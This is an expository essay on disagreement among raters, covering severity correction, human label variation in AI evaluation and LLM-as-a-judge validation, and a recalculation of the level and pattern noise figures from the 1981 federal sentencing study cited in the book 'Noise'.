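A good fit is less informative, because the model estimates from the data how much chance variation to expect. If all raters are equally idiosyncratic, they can all have mean squares near 1. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. The standardised gaps between actual and expected scores had a standard deviation of 1.015, almost exactly what the model predicts. Yet the typical gap (the root mean square) was 0.89 points on a scale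 from 1 to 5, even after the model had accounted for severity. The usual checks did not show how much disagreement was left. Not all of this disagreement is pattern noise, since the model also ignores that a summary can be fluent but inaccurate.

### Adding a term for rater and criterion

Some raters are strict about grammar and relaxed about content. An analyst can correct a rater's severity on each criterion by subtracting one more term from the right side of the equation, with a separate value for each pairing of rater and criterion. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models used as raters need such corrections too.

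This term captures one stable form of pattern noise. A rater who marks grammar strictly does so in essay after essay, so the estimate is based on dozens of marks. In the German test, 10 of the 54 pairings of rater and criterion deviated from the basic model by at least two standard errors, compared with about three expected by chance alone.

The analysis also included a term for each pairing of rater and essay. Only 3.9 percent of the 611 pairings showed a statistically significant deviation, no more than chance would produce. Raters may still have reacted differently to particular essays, because each pairing had only three marks, which made such reactions hard to detect. One rater gave an essay a total of 12 where the model expected 9.1, nearly a full level too high on every criterion, but even this difference was not statistically significant.

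When each rater marks each response only once, as in the opening worked example, no model can separate a rater's lasting reaction to a response from a passing one. Mignemi and colleagues include a term for each rater's severity towards each person, which they can estimate because the rater scores that person on several criteria. But if the rater gives all those scores in one sitting, a passing irritation and a lasting dislike produce the same low scores.

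### Correcting the human labels in an AI evaluation

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for its research on training language models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, which the study calls policies. Most were language models that differed in size and training. The others were human writers and a simple baseline, the first three sentences of the article.

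The data set holds 6,312 ratings. Many summaries had a single rater, but 371 had at least two. Agreement on those 371 was modest. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These figures are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s that the ratings varied little.

The model estimated a severity and a separate set of thresholds for each rater, so it could also detect raters who stay near the middle of the scale. Most raters were close to average severity. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale for many policies. A rater's estimates often varied between policies, though some were based on few ratings.

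Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then ranked the policies three ways: by raw average, by a related model without rater terms, and by the full model.

| Method | Leading language models, best first |
|---|---|
| Raw average | T5; a model trained on news summaries; the larger human-feedback model |
| Model without rater terms | T5; the larger human-feedback model; the model trained on news summaries |
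| Model with rater terms | The larger and smaller human-feedback models; T5; the model trained on news summaries |

In the full model, the two human-feedback models also moved ahead of the human-written summaries. The proposed explanation is that severe raters, including Rater 10, had graded the larger of these two models. A developer who relied on raw averages might therefore have chosen the wrong system.

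The new ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. The larger human-feedback model had already moved up a place under the statistical model without rater terms, so severity cannot explain that change. The full statistical model corrects for raters' use of the scale as well as their severity, and the study does not separate the two effects. A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate statistical model to each policy, because they could not estimate a joint one. Each of the 19 statistical models has its own zero point, and the study describes no step that puts them on one scale. Comparing quality across policies therefore has the same problem as comparing raters from groups that share no cases.

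The design also limited how much severity could distort the ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every policy's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The results show that trained raters of AI outputs can differ noticeably in severity and in how they use a scale, but not that correcting for these differences yields a better ranking.

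### Whether the correction is worth making

If severity is a small share of disagreement, removing it changes little. Removing all the level noise in the opening worked example would reduce system noise from 1.73 points to 1.63, or 6 percent, by the corrected estimates. In HealthBench, differences among physicians account for only 2.4 percent of the variance. On this view, a developer who wants graders to agree should work on other sources of disagreement.

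Defenders of the correction can answer that severity does more harm than its share of disagreement suggests. A harsh rater marks every response down, so the effect does not average out over cases as reactions to particular responses largely do. Severity also takes little data to estimate, because there is only one number per rater. In the German test, the 34 re-marked essays were enough to link 18 raters, and measurement error made up only about 2 percent of the variance in their estimated severities. The organisers would have had to repeat the marking to learn as much about raters' reactions to particular essays.

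How much this matters depends on who uses the scores. According to Winsteps, administrators of essay tests tend to skip the correction if random error is small, because they are not concerned with individual results. In 2009, most serious users of Linacre's software were in medicine, where panels are irregular and passing or failing matters a great deal to the candidate.

The best test of both arguments comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for each document. They then drew many smaller evaluations from these data and counted how often a repeat evaluation put systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. To remove severity,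 they subtracted the rater's average from each score and divided the result by the rater's standard deviation. This gives a z-score, and is a simpler method than the Rasch model.

When all raters did equal work and each marked every system's translation of a given document, z-scores usually helped only a little. They helped much more when a few raters did most of the work, or when a lenient rater could by chance receive most of one system's translations. But having the same rater mark every system's version of a document also solved much of the problem, and roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with having no such rule. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly for this reason, though later work such as *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) has adopted them.

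Glas, Jorgensen and ten Hove (2024), in *Reducing attenuation bias in regression analyses involving rating scale data*, give the general rule that if every rater judges every case, differences in severity do not affect the order of the cases, but they do matter when the score itself is of interest. A developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better can have the same raters grade both and leave severity uncorrected. But the reported share of criteria that a chatbot meets depends on the panel's average severity. The Rasch model sets that average to zero for each panel it analyses, so scores from two panels are comparable only if the panels share some raters or responses.

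## The view that disagreement often carries information about the case

Many researchers who collect human labels for machine learning now think that much of the disagreement between raters is informative, although correcting for severity and averaging several raters both treat it as a defect. When two careful raters mark the same response differently, the response may be ambiguous, the instructions may leave the question open, or the raters may have different values or expertise. If so, part of what *Noise* calls pattern noise is information about the case, and a majority vote discards it.

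### From "crowd truth" to human label variation

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues this from medical texts. Raters were asked which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms, in this case "antibiotics" and "typhus". One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every rater chose "treats". Another said that when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Some raters chose "treats" and others "prevents". A reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it does not state this. The raters' disagreement reflects that vagueness, which a single label would have hidden.

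Aroyo and Welty therefore proposed having about 15 people label each sentence and keeping the whole distribution of answers, which they called crowd truth. They still classed as low quality any rater who regularly disagreed with the crowd and with every other individual, but they first set aside the least clear sentences so as not to penalise people who had drawn a difficult batch.

Some of the disagreement came from expertise. One sentence mentioned a physician who discovered the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked haemophilia as the cause because they knew it was, whereas lay raters judged only what the sentence stated and marked no causal relation.

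Aroyo and Welty also claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but their practical proposal does not depend on this claim. Plank took a more modest position in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labels, arguing that "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. She counted slips of attention as errors, urged researchers to publish each rater's labels, and acknowledged that telling errors from plausible variation was an open problem.

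The idea has since spread widely. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven leading conferences, call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap". In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied people's choices between chatbot answers and traced most disagreements to causes such as vague requests and differences in style. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), more than 30 percent of the examples in two collections of such choices contain disagreement, and pure error explains fewer than a quarter of these. That last estimate depends on judgement, because the paper defines an error as a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, and a researcher has to decide which reasons are valid.

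Others prefer to decide task by task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal if the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

### Forced choices between acceptable answers

Raters can give different marks even when they agree about the case. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Suppose a criterion requires a chatbot's response to make clear when the user should seek urgent care, and the response advises calling a doctor "if things get worse". Two raters may each consider both "met" and "not met" reasonable, but the form accepts only one answer, so one rater picks "met" and the other picks "not met". Their marks differ, although they hold the same view of the response.

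An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, breaks the recorded marks down as follows:

recorded marks = forced-choice effects × rater error × stable response sets

A rater's stable response set contains every answer they would consistently endorse after careful thought. Rater error changes some of these sets, for example when a rater overlooks a reasonable answer. Forced-choice effects are the probabilities that a rater will pick each answer when their set contains more than one. The calculation uses matrix multiplication, but an example with 100 raters needs only arithmetic.

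| | Only "met" | Only "not met" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable response sets | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| After rater error | 20 | 26 | 54 |
| After the forced choice | 38 | 62 | |

Of the 60 raters who would accept both answers, 6 overlook the case for "met". The other 54 have to choose, and 18 pick "met" while 36 pick "not met". The final count is 38 for "met" and 62 for "not met".

In a large pool with these proportions, two raters chosen at random would give different marks 47 percent of the time (2 × 0.38 × 0.62). They would hold incompatible stable views, one accepting only "met" and the other only "not met", just 8 percent of the time (2 × 0.20 × 0.20). The majority could also have reversed without anyone changing their opinion of the response. If 36 of the 54 had leaned towards "met" instead, the count would have been 56 to 44 in favour of "met".

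An investigator cannot infer any of this from the recorded marks. A pool in which 38 percent of raters accept only "met" and 62 percent accept only "not met" would produce the same count, and Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many other mixtures would too. To find out which mixture is the real one, the investigator has to let at least some raters tick every answer they consider reasonable.

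Forced choices can add to any kind of noise. A rater who always marks "not met" when in doubt will look severe, and a severity correction will remove part of the effect. A rater who decides differently each time adds occasion noise. Guerdan and colleagues leave these differences out of their model by assuming that all raters have the same error rates and the same chances of picking each answer.

Their experiments tested machine graders, language models that score outputs in place of people. Developers usually collect several human ratings for each case, reduce them to one label and choose the machine grader that matches these labels most often. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, graders chosen this way performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with response sets. A machine grader can accept the same answers as people and still match few of their labels, because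 it picks a different answer when it has to choose only one.

The 31 percent is a maximum, and the benefit depends on how many raters had two answers in mind. The earlier version used online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", and nobody had recorded how many of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If 30 percent of them would have, the usual method selected a grader that made the same decision as the human pool on 55 percent of comments, while the best available grader did so on 84 percent. If none of them would have, the usual method selected the best grader, which matched the pool on 61 percent of comments, and the response-set measure that the researchers recommend selected one that matched it on only 6 percent.

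The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and define it clearly. In simulations, one rating per case with this option was as useful for choosing a machine grader as three ratings without it.

### Texts that divide people also divide language models

If disagreement comes from the case, different kinds of rater should disagree about the same cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using 14 political science classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes. The three researchers, all doctoral students, independently labelled 100 texts for each task, and 13 language models labelled the same texts under the same written rules.

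The researchers compared each model with one person at a time, and sorted the texts by whether the other two people agreed.

| | Other two people agree | Other two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the third person, seven tasks with higher human agreement | 89% | 66% |
| Model agrees with the third person, seven tasks with lower human agreement | 81% | 65% |

All the labels were yes or no, so whenever the three people disagreed, they split two to one. The right-hand column therefore shows how often the models sided with the human majority on those texts. They did so about two-thirds of the time, which is how often one of the three people, chosen at random, would be in the majority.

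The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the three people. Two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 25 percent of the time on these texts, compared with about 8 percent on the texts where the three people were unanimous. The 165 crowd workers whom Nakamura and colleagues recruited were also more divided on the texts that divided the three people.

This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the rules, and that a model is not necessarily wrong when it contradicts a single human label. The disputed texts may still have correct answers, since people and models would also disagree on a hard arithmetic problem. The models' labels are also not fully independent of the human ones, because the models were trained on human writing and may misread texts in the same ways people do. The experiment probably overstates how much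 trained professionals would disagree, because Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed most of the rules from published articles and held no training or practice round.

They also tested the instructions directly by writing clearer definitions and adding rules for mixed cases in a task about an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people who relabelled the texts had also written the new rules, which may have brought their views closer together. But most of the recent language models, which had only the written rules to go on, also agreed more with the people. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

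Higher agreement does not prove that the new labels are better. Aroyo and Welty describe an earlier project whose guidelines told raters to assume that geographic relations never change. One sentence reported that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to escape the chaos in the nation's capital. Raters had to label her as located in the capital, although the sentence can clearly mean that she had left. Raters who followed this rule would agree perfectly but could all be wrong, in which case the rule replaces noise with bias in the error equation.

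### Contested cases and lasting views

A case that leaves every rater undecided differs from one on which raters have firm but opposite views. Suppose one chatbot response is so vague that each rater would mark a criterion as met half the time, and another recommends a dose of a medicine. Half the raters always accept such advice, and the other half never do, because they think a chatbot should leave doses to a doctor. The marks on both responses split evenly, with a variance of 0.25. If the raters do not differ in average severity across all the responses, all of this variance goes into the rater-by-case interaction in both examples.

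A second round of marking would distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. The undecided raters would change about half their marks on the vague response, so its 0.25 is occasion noise. The raters with firm views would repeat their marks on the dose, so its 0.25 is stable pattern noise. Their views would also predict how they mark other responses that recommend doses. Real cases can fall in between, as when an undecided rater settles on one reading of a vague response and keeps to it.

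The remedies also differ. Physicians may disagree about chatbot answers partly because information is missing, and a test designer can supply it or reword the criterion. But if they disagree about whether chatbots should recommend doses, better wording will not settle the question. Somebody has to decide which view the test should follow, or report both views.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell which of the two dominates. It uses a data set in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was. The paper then divides the variation in these verdicts by source. If the verdicts varied mostly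 by sentence pair, this would suggest that some cases are hard for everyone. If they depended on who was judging whom, the raters would have lasting interpretations of their own.

| Source of variation in whether a judge accepts a label | Variance |
|---|---|
| The person judging | 1.16 |
| The sentence pair | 0.94 |
| The combination of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| The person who gave the label | 0.02 |

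Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe the task better than a single shared truth. Their figures support this only weakly. The largest variance component is how readily each judge accepted labels in general, which is a difference in severity. The combination of labeller and judge, which they regard as the hallmark of human label variation, accounts for only a quarter as much variance as the sentence pairs. The 16 combinations also include each person judging their own labels, which they may accept more readily. With only four people, all the estimates about raters are imprecise.

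Chew and colleagues themselves warn that lasting disagreement does not prove that more than one answer is right. Two raters may consistently agree because they use the same faulty shortcut, or because both are experts and the others are novices.

### The reply that noise is unwanted by definition

*Noise* defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements that, in the words Econlib quotes, "should ideally be identical", so its argument does not depend on anyone having made a mistake. Two judges may each have a defensible theory of punishment, but a defendant can still object to extra years in prison that depend on which judge was available. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, call sentencing "in part a lottery" for this reason. Sunstein told UChicago News that people should not gain or lose by the luck of who decides their case. Kahneman, Sibony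 and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, raise the same objection to patent decisions, which depend significantly on which examiner gets the application.

This argument is strong when an organisation makes one binding decision about a person. It shows that the organisation should settle on one answer, but not which one. A noise audit also cannot establish that judgements ought to be identical, because the auditor has to assume this beforehand.

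The argument applies only partly to grading AI outputs. Fairness to the one being graded is not a concern when a chatbot wrote the response, but anyone who relies on a test score has reason to object if other equally qualified graders would have produced a different one. Averaging the scores of a large panel can meet this objection without requiring the graders to agree, and the developer can also publish how they split. The two views conflict more sharply when a single mark has to serve as the correct answer, as when a developer checks a machine grader against human labels.

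### Evidence that would decide the matter for a grading task

Most of the dispute about a particular task is open to testing.

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Show raters their own earlier marks, unlabelled | They reject many of them | Error or passing variation |
| Let raters tick every acceptable answer | Raters who disagreed tick both | The forced choice |
| Clarify the criterion or add context | The marks converge | Unclear instructions or an ambiguous case |
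| Give the same raters more cases of the same type | They take the same sides | Lasting views |
| Compare the marks with an outside check, such as a confirmed diagnosis | One side is right more often | Mistakes or less expertise on the other side |

In the data that Chew and colleagues used, a typical rater rejected about 7 percent of their own labels after two months, though the rate varied widely between people. Carelessness therefore explains little of the disagreement for most of these raters. But a rater can also confidently repeat a mistake, which only an outside check can expose. No such check exists for questions of values, such as how much risk a chatbot should let a user take.

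## Whether pattern noise exceeds level noise in the professions

Few studies of professionals have the crossed design that separates level noise from pattern noise, because experts have little time for invented cases. The most detailed is the 1981 study of American federal judges, a main example in *Noise*. Its published figures support the book's claim about prison terms more strongly than the book does, but they also show that whether pattern noise exceeds level noise depends on the type of sentence and the mix of cases.

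### The 1981 study of federal judges

In the 1970s, federal judges could choose almost any sentence within wide legal limits, and Congress was considering a commission to write guidelines. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, measured how much the judges disagreed. Interviewers visited 264 judges in the autumn of 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them.

Each judge sentenced the offenders in 16 invented cases. A card for each case gave seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether the offender had pleaded guilty, the sum of money involved, and either whether a weapon was used or whether the offender belonged to a criminal organisation. Each fact took one of two extreme values. The criminal record, for example, was either clean or showed a dozen arrests and four convictions. The researchers balanced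 these values across the cards to measure each fact's effect separately.

Judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine in any way, and they stated how long the offender should actually serve. The average sentence was seven years in prison, 20 months of supervision and a fine of $1,536. Clancy and colleagues then divided the variance in sentences among the cases, the judges and the interactions between the two.

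| Decision | Cases | Judges | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Prison time | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Supervised time | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The judges' share corresponds to level noise and the interactions' share to pattern noise, including any occasion noise. Pattern noise is larger for prison time and fines, but level noise is larger for supervised time. The same people judged the same cases in one interview, so neither kind of noise is always larger, even within a single profession.

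Clancy and colleagues also combined the three parts of each sentence into one measure of severity, using each judge's own ratings of how severe various sentences were. Two judges who both imposed three years could therefore get different scores if one of them considered three years harsher. On this measure the judges' share was 65 percent and the interactions' share 15 percent. In a further analysis, differences in how judges perceived severity accounted for 39 percent of the variance, and differences in actual harshness for 16 percent. Offenders serve the same sentence however severe the judge thinks it is, so the 65 percent is weak evidence of level noise in the sentences they face.

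Among the 116 judges who answered all the relevant questions, region and attitudes explained about 40 percent of the variance in average prison terms. Southern judges and conservatives gave longer terms, as did judges who thought it important to keep offenders locked up so they could not reoffend.

The pattern noise in prison terms was not random either. Sixteen cases allow 15 independent comparisons, so if the interactions were pure chance, each comparison would account for about 2.3 percent of the total variance (34 / 15). The judges' differing reactions to robbery and fraud accounted for 11.7 percent, and their reactions to a criminal record for 4.8 percent. Their reactions to age, role, plea and the sum of money were each no larger than expected by chance. The judges therefore disagreed about prison terms mainly because they differed on how serious fraud is compared with robbery. Their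 main disagreement over fines was how much the sum of money should matter, which accounted for 36 percent of the variance.

The judges also had different aims. Interviewers asked each judge for the main purpose of the sentence in four of the 16 cases, and a majority named the same purpose in only three of the 16. Judges who wanted to rehabilitate an offender tended to give shorter prison terms than those who wanted to keep the offender off the streets. But the judges named the purpose after choosing the sentence, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

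### Why *Noise* reports different figures

Kahneman and colleagues report 2.4 years of level noise and 3.4 years of system noise for prison terms, and conclude that level noise and pattern noise are about equal. The mean squares that Clancy and colleagues published give a different result. The right-hand column below shows this new calculation, which is in neither the study nor the book.

| | *Noise* | Recalculated |
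|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 2.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Pattern noise | about 2.4 years | 3.5 years |
| System noise | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Pattern noise squared as a share of system noise squared | about half | 65% |

The recalculation uses the corrected formula from the opening worked example. The mean square is 116 for judges and about 12.2 for interaction, and there are 16 cases:

level noise² = (116 − 12.2) / 16 = 6.5, so level noise is about 2.5 years

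pattern noise² = 12.2, so pattern noise is about 3.5 years

Kahneman and colleagues explain in an endnote to the book that they adjusted the figures from Clancy and colleagues, who attribute 34 percent to interactions. Clancy and colleagues describe this share as a mixture of disagreement among judges about particular facts and the effect of facts in combination. The disagreement is pattern noise. A combination has an effect when, for example, a guilty plea shortens an accomplice's sentence but not a ringleader's, and this is not noise if all judges treat the combination in the same way. Kahneman and colleagues therefore moved 11 percentage points from interactions to cases, which raised cases from 45 to 56 percent, lowered interactions from 34 to 23 percent, and left the remaining 21 percent unchanged.

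That adjustment appears to be a mistake, because the share for cases already includes the effect of facts in combination. The sum of squares for cases (49,735) divided by the mean square (3,316) is 15, the number of independent comparisons among 16 cases. The line for cases therefore covers every difference among the 16 average sentences, whether it comes from one fact or several together. The interaction line contains the remaining variation, which is disagreement among judges.

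A figure in the endnote confirms this. Kahneman and colleagues calculated the variance of the 16 average sentences directly and got 15. Dividing the sum of squares for cases by the number of sentences (208 × 16 = 3,328) gives 14.9, which matches apart from rounding. This variance is therefore 45 percent of the total, as the original study reported, and the total is about 33.5. The book treated it as 56 percent, which gave a total of only 26.8 and left out more than a third of the noise.

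The book therefore understates both pattern noise and system noise. It puts the average difference between two judges' sentences for the same offender at 3.8 years. The same method, which assumes that sentences are normally distributed, gives about 4.9 years with the recalculated system noise.

For supervised time, level noise is slightly more than half of the noise variance under the corrected formula. For fines, pattern noise is 64 percent of the noise variance, almost the same share as for prison terms.

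### How the scale and the mix of cases change the answer

These calculations assume that a harsh judge adds the same number of years to every sentence. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge in another endnote that a harsh judge more likely adds a percentage. Suppose a judge gives 30 percent more than average in every case. In the book's figures, the average sentence is 1 year for the mildest case and 15.3 years for the gravest, so the judge adds about four months to the first and more than four and a half years to the second. The standard calculation counts the difference between the two additions as pattern noise, even though the judge is equally severe in both cases.

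The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If severity were entirely proportional, it would create squared pattern noise equal to squared level noise times the variance of the case averages, divided by the square of the overall average. That is 6.5 × 15 / 49, or about 2.0. Moving this amount from pattern noise to level noise reduces pattern noise's share from 65 to about 55 percent, which leaves it only slightly larger than level noise.

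The mix of cases matters more. Half of the 16 cases were robberies and half were frauds, so a judge who was hard on robbers and easy on fraudsters could look average overall. In a court that heard only robberies, the same judge would look harsh, and the disagreement about the two crimes would count as level noise. Calculating the components within each crime and averaging over the two gives about 10.1 for level noise squared and 8.6 for pattern noise squared, so level noise becomes the larger component even though the judges and their sentences are the same.

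This may help explain why Kahneman and colleagues treat asylum as an exception. Asylum judges all decide the same legal question, so a judge's general attitude towards asylum claims affects every case they hear. If they also decided tax disputes, part of that attitude's effect would count as pattern noise.

With yes-or-no decisions, the standard formula can also count a difference in severity as pattern noise. Suppose two judges sentence four offenders whose crimes differ in gravity. The strict judge imprisons the three with the gravest crimes, and the lenient judge imprisons only the one with the gravest crime. The judges differ only in severity, but the formula attributes half of the noise to pattern because they disagree on the middle two offenders and agree on the other two. This probably inflates the 53 percent for interactions in the decision whether to imprison.

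### The other studies behind the book's claim

Three other data sets in *Noise* have estimates of both components.

| Raters | Level noise, share of noise variance | Pattern noise, share of noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | 20% | 80% |
| Mock jurors, three scales | 37–39% | 61–63% |
| Statistical models of bail judges | 21% | 79% |

The underwriters' figures come from only 86 judgements by 48 underwriters, an average of fewer than two each, according to the book's notes. One or two premiums cannot reliably show whether an underwriter generally charges more than colleagues, so the 20/80 percent split is very uncertain.

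The mock jurors, who were not professionals, each considered ten cases in which companies had harmed people. They responded in one of three ways: by rating their outrage, by rating how severely they wanted to punish the company, or by awarding damages in dollars. Noise accounted for 51 percent of the variance in the punishment ratings and 94 percent in the dollar awards. Pattern noise made up almost the same share of the noise on all three scales, which at first looks like good support for the claim.

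But much of the pattern noise in dollars seems to have come from how jurors used the scale. When Kahneman and colleagues replaced each juror's awards with their rank order, noise fell from 94 to 49 percent of the variance. Removing level noise alone would have left it at about 90 percent (57 / 63), because pattern noise made up 57 percent of the total variance (61 percent of 94) and real differences between cases made up 6 percent. The book's explanation is that each juror chose an arbitrary figure for the first case and scaled the others to match. A juror who awards ten times as much as another in every case is more generous with damages, but the standard formula classifies much of that difference as pattern noise.

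The study of bail judges is much larger. Researchers fitted a statistical model to the past decisions of each of 173 judges, then applied every model to the same 141,833 cases, which produced the crossed design that real courts lack. Pattern noise was 26 percent of the total variance and level noise 7 percent. Since bail is a yes-or-no decision, some of the 26 percent may come from differences in severity, as in the example of the four offenders. Some may also come from chance features of a judge's past cases that were fitted as if they were personal rules. Applying a model to more cases does not remove such errors, because the model repeats them each time. Pattern noise was almost four times as large as level noise, so these problems would have to be large to reverse the order.

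An older study of federal judges also suggests that pattern noise exceeds level noise. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) describes how Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent judges the real reports on 20 offenders in 1974 and asked what sentences they would impose. In one case the harshest and mildest sentences were more than 17 years apart. A few judges were consistently severe or lenient, but most had similar averages and disagreed about which offenders deserved more. This looks like pattern noise, although Hofer and colleagues give no variance shares. They also cite an analysis by Brian Forst and Charles Wellford, in which interactions again explained more than judges' general severity did. That analysis used the same interviews as Clancy and colleagues, so it is not independent support.

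### What a single case or a single judge can show

Most other evidence of noise among professionals comes from studies that cannot compare level noise with pattern noise. For example, in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, Uhl and Pickett (2025) analysed the answers of 232 candidates in a Polish examination for future judges. The candidates had 390 minutes to read the same court file, pass sentence and justify it. Some chose a small fine and others a long prison term.

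The examination avoids two weaknesses of earlier research. The file was more than 100 pages long, whereas critics could say that the federal judges in 1981 disagreed because seven facts were too few. The candidates also had reason to take care, because the result affected their careers. They were all early in their careers, so differences in experience can explain little of the disagreement.

But every candidate sentenced the same offender, so the examination measures only system noise. Alongside its account of the study, Cambridge's Institute of Criminology remarked that a judge can be the harshest in the district without knowing it. That is plausible, but it describes level noise, which the examination could not isolate.

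Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can use court records to measure level noise but not pattern noise, because each case has only one judge. Studies of patent examiners and of officials who place children in foster care have the same limitation.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that such studies understate noise by at least a factor of two, because pattern noise exceeds level noise. This may be right, but the records cannot support it, because the calculation assumes that pattern noise is larger, which is the point in question.

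The limitation matters when a court tries to reduce noise. Hofer and colleagues compared judges' average sentences before and after detailed federal sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987. They found that the differences between these averages shrank modestly, though not for every type of crime or in every city. They call these differences the "tip of the iceberg", because judges with equal averages can still disagree about individual offenders. The guidelines also prescribed how much weight each fact should have, so they may have reduced pattern noise too, but comparing averages would not show this.

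Records can sometimes show that pattern noise exists. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide for economists who use random assignment to judges, explains how. Suppose two bail judges each release 70 percent of defendants. If they differ only in severity, they would release the same people, and their defendants should have the same later outcomes on average. If one judge's defendants commit many more new crimes, the judges are probably releasing different people. This inference requires that assignment was random and that the judges affect defendants only through the bail decision. Even then, it does not show how large the pattern noise is, because two judges could release very different people who happen to reoffend at the same rate.

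In a study often cited as evidence of noise at work, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) separated the individual rater's effect on performance ratings from the employee's performance. But few workplaces have several managers who all rate the same employees, so a rater's effect in such data often combines general leniency with reactions to particular people, as it did in the emergency-department ratings of medical students. Kahneman and colleagues describe research on personnel decisions as consistent with their ordering, but studies that merge the two components are equally consistent with the reverse.

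### Whether strict judges are strict in every case

Studies of appeal courts can avoid these problems, because several judges decide the same real case. *Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026) uses more than 2,900 such cases from five settings, including the US Supreme Court and appeal courts in Norway and São Paulo. It tests an assumption that economists call monotonicity, which is that a judge who is stricter than another overall is at least as strict in every case.

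The assumption that a stricter judge is stricter in every case often fails. In *Are strict judges always strict?*, a BI Norwegian Business School article about his own research, Sigstad reports that in up to 50 percent of the cases where judges disagreed, a judge with a lenient record voted for the tougher outcome while a stricter colleague voted against it.

These reversals are evidence of pattern noise, because differences in severity alone would never produce them. Their frequency also gives a rough idea of its size. If judges' severity and their reactions to particular cases are both normally distributed and vary equally, the generally stricter of two judges would give the shorter sentence in 25 percent of cases. With the recalculated noise for the federal judges in 1981, the figure would be about 30 percent. It would reach 50 percent only if overall severity did not help predict which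 judge would be harsher in a given case.

But Sigstad's "up to 50 percent" is a maximum, so it cannot be taken as the figure for all five courts. The judges he studied also voted for or against an outcome instead of choosing a number of years, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Appeal judges also usually discuss a case before they vote, which can hide disagreement or create it.

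Sigstad nevertheless defends the use of judges' average severity in research. Economists compare people who drew strict judges with people who drew lenient ones, for example to learn whether prison makes reoffending more likely. This comparison works under a weaker condition, average monotonicity, which requires only that the judges who vote for the tougher outcome in a case are stricter on average than those who do not. Suppose three judges choose prison in 80, 50 and 30 percent of all cases, and in one case the first and third vote for prison but the second does not. The third judge's vote breaks the strict order, but average monotonicity still holds because the two who voted for prison have an average rate of 55 percent, above the second judge's 50.

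Sigstad found that violations of the stricter assumption caused little bias in such research, because they tend to cancel out. But Mungan's (2026) *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* uses a theoretical model to show that judges who weigh evidence rationally can violate even the weaker condition if they begin without strong presumptions. Even if violations cancel out in the research, that does not help a defendant, who gets one decision from one judge or panel.

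### Medicine

Medicine has a large literature on disagreement, but the main attempt to sort that disagreement by type of noise does not establish whether pattern noise exceeds level noise. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (2025) reviewed 14 studies and identified level noise in eight and pattern noise in seven. These counts measure how often the review identified each type, not how large it was.

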